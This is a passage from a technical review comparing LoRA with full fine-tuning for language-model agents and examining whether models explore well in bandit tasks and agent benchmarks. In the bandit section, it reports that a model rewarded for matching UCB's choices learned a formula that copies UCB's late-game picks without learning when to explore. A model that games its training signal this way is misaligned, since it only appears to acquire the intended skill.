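*TIMEWARP* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) found a similar problem with agents that browse websites. The benchmark has an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, each in six designs from different periods of the web. Qwen-3 4B learned to imitate the actions, written reasoning, plans and notes in GPT-5's demonstrations. Full fine-tuning raised its success rate from 20.4% to 37.7%. In a separate test on one design, LoRA at ranks 4, 8 and 16 did much worse than full fine-tuning. The LoRA agents took fewer steps, partly because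 they tended to stop early with a wrong answer.

### Does the type of training signal explain the disagreement?

Both of these agents learned from demonstrations, while the successes at very low rank came from reinforcement learning. For travel booking, a rough calculation makes it unlikely that this difference matters because the demonstrations contained more information than the adapters could hold. If each of the 1,912 training conversations had 17 turns, the longest possible path, and each turn had 100 tokens, the total would be about 3.3 million tokens, or 3.3 million bits at one bit per token. The smallest adapter had 13 million parameters, enough for about 26 million bits.

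Two other results from Dennis and colleagues suggest that the adapter did not lack capacity. If capacity were the limit, the travel agent's score should rise with rank, but it was 2.50 at rank 16 and 2.10 at rank 128. LoRA should also have a higher loss than full fine-tuning, but at rank 32 it reached a loss of 0.81 on held-out conversations, while full fine-tuning got no lower than 0.89.

Dennis and colleagues nevertheless conclude that procedures require high-rank updates. They subtracted the original weights from the fully fine-tuned ones and found that the best rank-128 approximation of the difference would capture only 43% to 51% of its squared size. LoRA therefore could not reproduce this update, but a different low-rank update might still work, because full fine-tuning does not restrict its changes to low rank and many of them may have little effect on behaviour. Cutting the full update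 down to rank 128 and testing the resulting agent would be more direct.

The loss figures suggest another way to reconcile the studies, which is that LoRA may match full fine-tuning on loss and still produce a worse agent. Thinking Machines Lab judged supervised fine-tuning by its loss, and Dennis and colleagues' LoRA models also did well by that measure. But an agent that predicts its demonstrator well can still fail when it acts alone, because its errors compound.

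The training settings may also have contributed to the poor results. Dennis and colleagues followed most of Thinking Machines Lab's advice, with adapters on all the main layers and a learning rate ten times that of full fine-tuning, but they set the scaling factor s to twice the rank. The product BA is a sum of r terms, and each term has the same expected size after the first training step. Dividing the sum by r keeps the first update the same size at every rank, but making s proportional to r cancels this division. The first update was therefore about eight times as large at rank 128 as at rank 16, which could explain why the travel agent got worse. The scaling factor cannot explain the poor result at rank 16, where s was 32, the value Thinking Machines Lab used.

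The LoRA agents may also have trained for too long. Dennis and colleagues report training the full travel model for 20 epochs (passes through the data) and keeping the version with the lowest held-out loss. They also list 20 epochs for LoRA but do not mention selecting a version this way. LoRA's held-out loss began to rise after the third epoch, so if they tested the final version, overfitting may account for part of the gap.

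Ishmam and Marino list only one learning rate for the web experiment, 0.00001. That is reasonable for full fine-tuning, but if they also used it for LoRA, it was probably about ten times too low. The web result is therefore weaker evidence against LoRA than the customer-service results.

Another explanation is that the source of the training text matters more than the amount of information in it. Liu and colleagues' method, SRPO, trains a model on its own attempts and rates every token, so the signal is dense. LoRA at rank 128 still reached 97.8% of full fine-tuning's accuracy on a set of competition maths problems. Learning from Claude's conversations may require a larger change, because imitation can move a model further from its prior than reinforcing its own attempts does.

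But imitation does not always need full fine-tuning. *Efficient Multimodal Planning Agent for Visual Question-Answering* (Chen, Geng and colleagues, 2026) trained a 7B model to decide which searches would help to answer a question about an image. The model learned from 98,806 examples, but each answer was one of four letters and so carried at most 2 bits. LoRA at rank 32 performed about as well as full fine-tuning. At rank 8, the training loss stopped improving early and the loss on held-out examples rose sharply. Chen and colleagues attribute this to a lack of capacity, but a rank-8 adapter should easily hold the answers, which together contained under 200,000 bits. Unstable training may have been the cause instead.

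The type of training signal therefore explains at most part of the disagreement. The studies also differ in task length, measure of success and how much new material the model had to learn. None of them compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on one multi-step agent task under both imitation and reinforcement learning. TWOSOME's agents, trained with LoRA and PPO, completed every cooking and household task they were trained on, so a low-rank update can be enough for a short task in a simple environment. For a long procedure learned from demonstrations, the safest course is to compare LoRA with a fully fine-tuned agent on complete attempts at the task, since the loss alone can be misleading.

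### Does LoRA preserve the original model's abilities?

Freezing the original weights W does not guarantee that the model keeps what it already knows. The model's behaviour depends on the sum W + (s/r)BA, and a low rank does not limit how large the update (s/r)BA can become. Changing only 13 parameters raised accuracy on maths problems by 15 points, so even a tiny update can have a large effect.

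LoRA often changes the model less than full fine-tuning does. *What Broke & Why* found that in reinforcement learning, the total change to the weights was about a seventh as large with LoRA. Full fine-tuning also altered the layers that convert tokens to and from numbers, which LoRA left unchanged. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* cites a study of instruction tuning in which LoRA shifted the model's token probabilities less. An agent that changes less should keep more of its prior, both good and bad.

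*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024) examined where forgetting comes from. Any weight matrix is a sum of components, each with an input direction, an output direction and a strength. Full fine-tuning mostly adjusted the strongest original components slightly, while LoRA often added strong new components with directions unlike any of the original ones, which the paper calls intruder dimensions.

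LoRA forgot less than full fine-tuning when LLaMA2-7B was trained on code or maths and then tested on common-sense questions. It also forgot less when RoBERTa, a smaller model, was trained on six text-classification tasks and then tested on how well it still predicted its pre-training text. This held even when the LoRA and fully fine-tuned versions of RoBERTa had learned their new task equally well. But some choices of learning rate and scaling factor made LoRA forget more than full fine-tuning, with almost the same accuracy on the new task.

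Shuttleworth and colleagues then weakened the intruder dimensions after training. The models got much better at predicting pre-training text and lost very little performance on the new task, which is good evidence that intruder dimensions cause forgetting rather than merely accompany it. When they trained models on several tasks in a row, intruder dimensions accumulated, and models trained with LoRA tended to forget more of the earlier tasks. An agent that learns one environment after another with the same adapter could have this problem.

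The image-question agent of Chen and colleagues is a clearer example of LoRA preserving what a model could already do. After training the model to choose searches, they asked it to answer the questions itself. The original model averaged 59.9 out of 100 without any search results, and the LoRA version averaged 58.4. The fully fine-tuned version no longer responded properly to ordinary questions. They suspect that it had adapted too closely to the training instructions, which always asked for a single letter.

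Even the LoRA version lost some ability, averaging 60.7 against the original model's 64.6 when the prompt included results from both an image search and a text search. The paper also compares only one configuration of each method and gives no scores for the fully fine-tuned model's answers. That model might not have failed with a shorter training run or some ordinary questions in its training data.

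Storing the adapter separately is a simple way to avoid such losses. In their main system, Chen and colleagues used the trained model only to choose the searches and the original model to produce the answers, which raised the average score from 63.0 to 65.3. With LoRA, both can share one copy of the original weights, because switching the adapter off restores the original model exactly, whereas a fully fine-tuned agent would need a second complete copy. Switching works when the engineer knows which steps need the new behaviour, but an agent that needs its old and new abilities in the same step still depends on how well training preserved the old ones.

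## Can training teach a model to explore?

An agent can discover that its prior is wrong only by trying actions that the prior rates poorly. Reinforcement learning on task reward does little to encourage this directly, because an action that only yields information earns no reward by itself. Researchers usually study exploration in the simplest problem that requires it, the multi-armed bandit.

### Bandits, regret and greed

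A bandit, named after the slot machine, offers K actions called arms. Each arm a pays a random reward with an unknown average μ(a), and nothing else changes between rounds. The agent sees only the reward of the arm it pulls. Its regret is the average reward it gives up by not always pulling the best arm, whose average is μ*:

Regret(T) = Σ ( μ* − μ(aₜ) ), summed over rounds t = 1 to T.

Suppose one arm pays 1 with probability 0.5 and another pays 1 with probability 0.6. A greedy agent tries each arm once, then always pulls the one with the higher average so far. There is a 0.5 × 0.4 = 20% chance that the worse arm pays on its first pull and the better arm does not. The better arm's average is then 0, and the worse arm's average stays above 0 because it has paid once. The agent never returns to the better arm, so it earns an average of 0.1 less per round than it would by pulling that arm.

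The upper confidence bound rule (UCB), of which UCB1 is one version, avoids this by pulling the arm with the highest value of

Q(a) + C √( log t / N(a) ).

Here Q(a) is the arm's average reward so far, N(a) is the number of times the agent has pulled it, t is the number of rounds so far and C is a constant. The second term keeps growing for an arm the agent doesn't pull. Suppose C = 0.5, the better arm failed on its only pull, and the worse arm has averaged 0.5 over nine pulls. The worse arm then scores 0.75 and the better arm scores 0.76, so the agent tries the better arm again.

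Thompson sampling instead explores through random draws. It keeps a probability distribution for each arm's average reward, draws one value from each distribution and pulls the arm with the highest draw. If it starts by treating all averages between 0 and 1 as equally likely, it still has a one in six chance of pulling the better arm next.

### Early language models in bandit tasks

*Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 on a five-armed bandit. The best arm gave a reward 60% of the time and the others 40%. The prompt contained the history of play, and the models received no further training. In over 60% of 500-round runs with a basic prompt, GPT-4 never chose the best arm after the early rounds, which the paper calls a suffix failure. When asked for a probability for each arm instead of a single choice,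 GPT-4 had the opposite problem and kept choosing all the arms about equally often.

Only GPT-4 explored well, and only when the prompt gave a hint to explore, summarized each arm's average reward and asked for step-by-step reasoning. With this prompt, it never chose the best arm in the second half of 3% of the 200-round runs, compared with 12% when the prompt listed the raw history instead of the summary. Such a summary is easy to write for five arms, but much harder for a household with thousands of possible situations.

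These models are now far out of date, but the study also showed that short-term reward is a poor measure of exploration. Over 100 rounds, GPT-4 with the basic prompt had a higher median reward than UCB, but in five of its ten runs it never chose the best arm in the last 50 rounds.

### How comparisons and names distort learning

An agent also has to remember correctly what its experiments showed. Hayes, Yax and Palminteri (2024), in *Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners*, found that four models valued an option partly by how it compared with the options shown beside it. If a machine paying $20 always appears beside one paying $15, and a machine paying $30 always appears beside one paying $35, a learner with this bias may later prefer the $20 machine to the $30 one, because the $20 machine was the better of its pair.

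With explicit comparisons of the rewards added to the prompt, accuracy within the familiar groups rose from 74.6% to 81.5%, but accuracy in a later test with new pairings fell from 77.1% to 73.4%.

The names of the actions can matter more than their rewards. *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) used three arms with fixed rewards of 75, 50 and 25, so one pull of each was enough to find the best. Only the arms' names were changed. The table shows regret in a clothing recommendation task, where 0 means always choosing the best arm and 1 means always choosing the worst. UCB, which ignores names, scores 0.15.

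| Model | Random names | "Highest" pays most | "Highest" pays least | Suitable clothes pay most | Suitable clothes pay least |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.86 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 0.47 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.07 | 0.91 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.56 |

Relying on the prior beat UCB when the options' names were accurate, because exploration was unnecessary, but when the names were misleading, the same prior kept Qwen and OLMo from discovering that it was wrong. An option called "Highest" usually is the highest, so Austin and colleagues go too far in counting any influence of the names as a departure from sound decision-making. The models erred by skipping a test that risked little reward and would have protected them from a large loss.

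Qwen and OLMo were also much more likely to switch arms after a negative reward than after a positive one, even though the best available reward was −25 in one version of the game. Adding both a warning about misleading names and an instruction to explore made the models try more arms. This usually lowered regret when the names were misleading and raised it when they were accurate.

### Working out the right action without taking it

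In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) studied why Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters explore poorly. The models chose among coloured buttons for 50 rounds. With ten buttons and written reasoning, the smallest model tried 40% of the buttons on average and the two larger models tried 65%. Without written reasoning, all three tried only about 25%. With 20 buttons, even the largest models tried only 45%. After about ten rounds, the models stopped trying new buttons and settled on the best one they had found.

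The smallest model also tended to repeat the most frequent action in its history. When the researchers gave the models records of random play in which one action recurred up to 100 times, the 2B model chose the most frequent action 96% of the time, even when its reward was low, compared with 14% for the 27B model. Schmied and colleagues suggest that this copying comes from pre-training, which is plausible because a phrase that has occurred many times in a text is likely to occur again. Self-delusion, in which a model treats its own past choices as if an expert had made them, would have a similar effect.

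The 27B model mostly avoided copying but remained greedy. To check whether it lacked a good method, the researchers told it to write out the UCB algorithm, calculate each button's score and act on the result. It worked out the right button in 87% of decisions. The paper reports that in these cases it pressed the right button 21% of the time and the best button it had already tried 58% of the time. The paper's chart suggests that these are shares of all decisions, which would mean the model followed its correct calculations 24% of the time.

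By the paper's definitions, the right button is either the best one already tried or one the model has never pressed. The model therefore tended to avoid untried buttons even when it had calculated that pressing one was the right choice. When the researchers made the agent try every button once at the start, the 27B model came close to UCB's performance, so it could use information in this simple game once it had it.

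### Training with rewards and with demonstrations

Schmied and colleagues then trained the 2B and 9B models by reinforcement learning on the rewards from the buttons, and regret fell for both. With ten buttons, the 2B model's coverage rose by 12 percentage points after 30,000 updates, although it had fallen at first. In histories with up to ten repetitions, the model's rate of copying fell from 70% to 35%, but it stayed high when an action had recurred many times.

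A bonus of 1 for pressing an untried button during training had a larger effect, raising coverage from 50% to 70%. The bonus solves a credit assignment problem, because the agent gets it immediately, while the benefit of finding a better button is spread over many later rounds. But it rewards only novelty, so with 1,000 buttons and 50 rounds, an agent that had learned to keep pressing new ones would do little better than random play.

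Written reasoning was also important during training. The 2B model trained by reinforcement learning without it barely matched the untrained model with it. Doubling the reasoning allowance to 512 tokens brought the trained 2B model to the level of the trained 9B model.

Imitation worked better than training on reward alone. After supervised fine-tuning on 32,000 games played by UCB, the 2B model had about as little regret as UCB. UCB, unlike an expert with inside knowledge, sees only past pulls and rewards, as the model does, so its games include the experiments an uninformed agent needs to make.

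### How a good average can hide failed runs

*When Greedy Wins* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared imitation and reinforcement learning in more detail, using Qwen 2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. The models trained on five-armed bandits lasting 50 rounds. For imitation, they learned from 32,000 UCB decisions with the calculations written out. For reinforcement learning, the study tried three kinds of reward: the reward drawn from the chosen arm, a less noisy one based on that arm's true average, and a reward of 1 for making the same choice as UCB.

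The table shows results for the 7B model in 64 test games of 300 rounds, six times as long as the training games. "Best arm lost" is the share of games in which the agent never pulled the best arm after round 50.

| Agent | Average reward, 50 rounds | Average reward, 300 rounds | Best arm lost (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy algorithm | 0.91 | 1.01 | 25.0 |
| UCB | 0.91 | 1.04 | 3.1 |
| Qwen, untrained | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.0 |
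| Qwen, imitation of UCB | 0.92 | 1.05 | 6.2 |
| Qwen, rewarded with the arm's payment | 0.81 | 1.01 | 1.6 |
| Qwen, rewarded by the arm's true average | 0.84 | 1.01 | 3.1 |
| Qwen, rewarded for matching UCB | 0.92 | 1.05 | 7.8 |

All forms of training raised the average reward, and the improvement lasted well beyond 50 rounds. But every trained model sometimes abandoned the best arm, which the untrained model never did. The trained models also chose the best arm almost always in some games and very rarely in the others.

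An invented example shows how the average can hide this. Suppose each pull of the wrong arm lowers the total reward by 0.1. A careful agent makes 20 such pulls in the first 100 rounds and another 20 in the next 900. A hasty agent makes five, then settles on one arm for good, but in 10% of games it settles on the wrong one.

| Average regret | After 100 rounds | After 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Careful agent | 2.0 | 4.0 |
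| Hasty agent | 1.4 | 10.4 |

The hasty agent looks better in a short test because the losses from its failures have not had time to build up. Training on 50-round games favours hasty agents for the same reason.

The best-arm figures are only modest evidence that training causes this problem. The highest rate, 7.8%, is five games out of 64, and a split as uneven as five against none would occur by chance about 6% of the time. The untrained model also had no such games partly because it kept pulling inferior arms instead of settling on one.

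The agents' written reasoning is stronger evidence. The model that earned rewards for matching UCB settled on a different formula, which it mentioned in 98% of its explanations:

Q(a) + C √( log(N(a) + 1) / N(a) ).

This replaces the total number of rounds with the number of times the arm itself has been pulled, so the score of a neglected arm never rises. In the earlier example, the better arm, with one failure, would stay at 0.42. The worse arm would score above 0.5 as long as its average stayed near 0.5, so the agent would never return to the better arm. Chen and colleagues explain that late in a game UCB mostly picks the arm with the highest average, so a student can match most of its choices without learning when to explore.

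A model fine-tuned by imitation on games with rewards of 0 and 1 also made arithmetic errors when rewards were negative, and sometimes made choices that contradicted its own calculations. Reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for matching UCB's choices carried over more reliably to new kinds of reward. The 3B model failed to learn from the arm-based reward but could learn from UCB's choices, so a small model may need guidance from an algorithm such as UCB.

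### Exploring larger environments

A bandit problem tests whether an agent tries all its options, but in a household or a shop the agent must also work out where useful information might be. *Look Before You Leap* measured this by letting agents explore unfamiliar environments in ALFWorld, ScienceWorld and a crafting game for up to 100 steps without a task. It then counted how many of a list of places, objects and possible actions each agent had discovered.

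Training on task success with GRPO reduced this coverage from 28.5% to 18.8% for Qwen3-4B, and from 22.2% to 12.6% for Qwen2.5-7B. Part of the drop may reflect a tendency to finish quickly. In ScienceWorld, the trained Qwen2.5-7B stopped after an average of seven steps, compared with 63 before training. An agent rewarded only for completing tasks has no incentive to continue once the task seems finished, or when there is no task.

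The study's remedy is to alternate ordinary task training with exploration training, where the reward is coverage. The table shows average task success across the three environments. In the last column, the agent first explores and summarizes what it found, then attempts the task with that summary in its prompt.

| Model and training | Starts the task directly (%) | Explores first (%) |
|---|---|---|
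| Qwen2.5-7B, tasks only | 68.4 | 67.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, tasks and exploration | 70.9 | 73.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, tasks only | 73.9 | 73.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, tasks and exploration | 77.2 | 79.5 |

Exploration training helped even when the agent started the task without exploring first. Among failed attempts, the share of repeated actions fell from 63.4% to 24.9%, and the rate of recovery from errors rose from zero to 20.1%. Exploring first improved results further but required extra steps in the environment, which might be a drawback for a robot. The reward also requires a list of things worth discovering, which is easy to produce for a simulated kitchen but not for an unfamiliar one.

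*Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) avoids the need for such a list with training that covers several attempts at the same task and counts rewards across all of them. An experiment that fails in one attempt can therefore earn credit if it helps in a later one. The paper reports gains over ordinary reinforcement learning of 11% on Sokoban, 14% on Minesweeper and 19% on WebShop.

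Demonstrations can also teach a model to explore if they include exploration. *Clearing the Fog* (Guan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that only 0.1% of the actions in human demonstrations from WebShop were exploratory, such as opening the next page of results or going back. A model fine-tuned on demonstrations took no such actions in the paper's test. Existing methods that added reinforcement learning raised the share to at most about 1%, because an agent that never opens the second page cannot learn that doing so helps.

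Their method, SAFARI, uses GPT-4o as a teacher to generate new demonstrations. The teacher records its attempts as a tree, with notes on dead ends, so it can return to an earlier branch. The researchers keep successful trajectories and penalise long ones, then fine-tune the student on the result. In a second stage, they compare the student's proposed action with the teacher's in the same situation, simulate continuations to estimate which action leads to more reward, and train the student on these preferences with DPO.

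The table compares SAFARI on WebShop with IPR, the strongest earlier method in their tests, using an 8B Llama model for both.

| Tasks, grouped by IPR's reward | Number of tasks | IPR | SAFARI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (reward of 1) | 80 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Medium (0.5 to 1) | 74 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Hard (below 0.5) | 44 | 0.23 | 0.45 |
| All | 198 | 0.70 | 0.72 |

Guan and colleagues conclude that exploration helps most on hard tasks and slightly hurts performance on easy ones. But they grouped the tasks by IPR's own results, which exaggerates this pattern, because any different agent with the same overall score would tend to look worse on the "easy" tasks and better on the "hard" ones. Across all the groups, SAFARI's advantage over IPR was only 0.02, though it was larger on a database task, where SAFARI scored 0.73 and IPR 0.67. SAFARI also depends on its teacher, GPT-4o. When it was trained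 on the original demonstrations instead of GPT-4o's, its WebShop reward fell from 0.72 to 0.66, and Guan and colleagues note that the teacher's knowledge may limit what the student learns to explore.

### Having the model carry out an algorithm

Another approach leaves the weights alone and uses the language model to perform the steps of an algorithm that already explores well. Arumugam and Griffiths (2025), in *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents*, did this with posterior sampling, which extends Thompson sampling to tasks with many steps. The agent keeps a written description of what it knows about the environment and how uncertain it is. It then repeats these steps:

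1. One call to the language model reads the description and proposes a complete guess about the environment.
2. Further calls choose the actions that would be best if the guess were true.
3. After the attempt, another call updates the description with the results.

In the word game Wordle, for example, the guess is a possible target word, and the agent plays as if that word were correct. The feedback rules out many other words. None of the prompts told the model to explore, because choosing a guess at random already ensures that it will.

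With GPT-4o, this posterior-sampling agent used its attempts more effectively than other language-model agent designs, both in Wordle and in opening a lock with 720 possible codes. In Wordle, even the best of the other designs running on DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model, was not significantly better.

The method works only if the model performs each step well. In a small task about swimming against a river's current, GPT-4o could not keep track of the possible outcomes. With o1-mini, the agent did about as well as the ordinary algorithm, but planning problems returned when Arumugam and Griffiths made the river longer. The model's guesses also have to vary enough. In a five-armed bandit, the agent often behaved greedily at the standard sampling temperature of 1, and explored more like Thompson sampling when they made the model's output more random. Training that makes a model's outputs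 more alike could therefore weaken this kind of exploration.

A poor prior also remains a problem. In a customer-service task, GPT-4o listed possible causes of a fault and gave each a probability, but it sometimes left out the real cause. The algorithm cannot recover from this, just as reweighting cannot recover an action with prior probability zero. When the researchers made sure the list included the real cause, the agent did far better than the alternatives.

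Unlike a model trained to imitate UCB, an agent built this way cannot gradually drift into a greedier algorithm, because ordinary code fixes the order of the steps. However, the language model can still perform a step badly.

### Do the strongest current models still explore badly?

Most of the models in these experiments are small or old, and exploration has improved with general ability. In *Look Before You Leap*, GPT-4.1 discovered 49.3% of the listed items and Claude Opus 4.5 discovered 89.5%, both without special training in exploration. Opus's notes raised the success rate of a separate Qwen3-4B agent by 8.6 percentage points, whereas Qwen3-4B's own notes lowered it by 2.2 points. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, whose games come without instructions, is further evidence that a current model can learn an unfamiliar environment efficiently.

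The improvement has been uneven. *Failing to Explore* (2026) found that simple explore-then-exploit programs consistently beat language models on its interactive search tasks. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), GPT-5 had to learn from noisy results which agent to delegate work to. It explored more than two other models did, but it still often chose one agent almost exclusively, whereas UCB divided its choices more gradually.

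*RoboQuest* (2026) tested newer models on tasks harder than bandits. The models controlled a robot and had to search for hidden information, inspect objects and test how those objects worked. They failed in most episodes, although they could reliably carry out the physical skills when the researchers gave them the hidden information. The table shows the causes of failure.

| Cause of failure (%) | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1 Sol |
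|---|---|---|---|
| Missing evidence | 43 | 43 | 46 |
| Wrong decision | 23 | 31 | 25 |
| Failed execution | 21 | 19 | 18 |
| Side effects | 13 | 7 | 12 |

Missing evidence was the most common cause of failure for all three models, so gathering information remains a weakness in physical tasks. However, these figures are shares of failures, so if an agent improved at everything else, missing evidence would cause a larger share of its failures even if it explored just as well.

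Results are better when the experiments take place in text. *Openhagen Worlds* (Lorup, 2026) presents puzzles, such as finding a counterfeit coin, locating a fault in a circuit or working out a chemical reaction, in which an agent chooses experiments within a budget and then commits to an answer. On the harder set of 84 puzzles, GPT-6.1 Sol solved 85%, while a program that tracks every possibility consistent with the evidence solved 94%. In the longest puzzles, which require eight or more answers about one hidden system, the model solved 8 of 14 and the program solved 13.

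Some of these failures come from poor analysis rather than poor exploration. On the standard levels of one kind of puzzle, running every allowed experiment in a fixed order and analysing the results perfectly solved at least 98% of cases, so the difficulty lay in the analysis. In puzzles about discovering a rule, the same approach solved between 2% and 28%, so the choice of experiments mattered much more.

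Extra reasoning can also make up for much of the apparent weakness. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 32 of the 84 harder puzzles at its default setting and 57 at maximum effort with a much larger token limit. Training a 9B model to imitate its own successful attempts and some from a teacher had a smaller effect, raising success from 9.0% to 14.8% on standard puzzles of the kinds it had practised. Lorup attributes part of that gain to better formatting of actions, so it does not reflect exploration alone.
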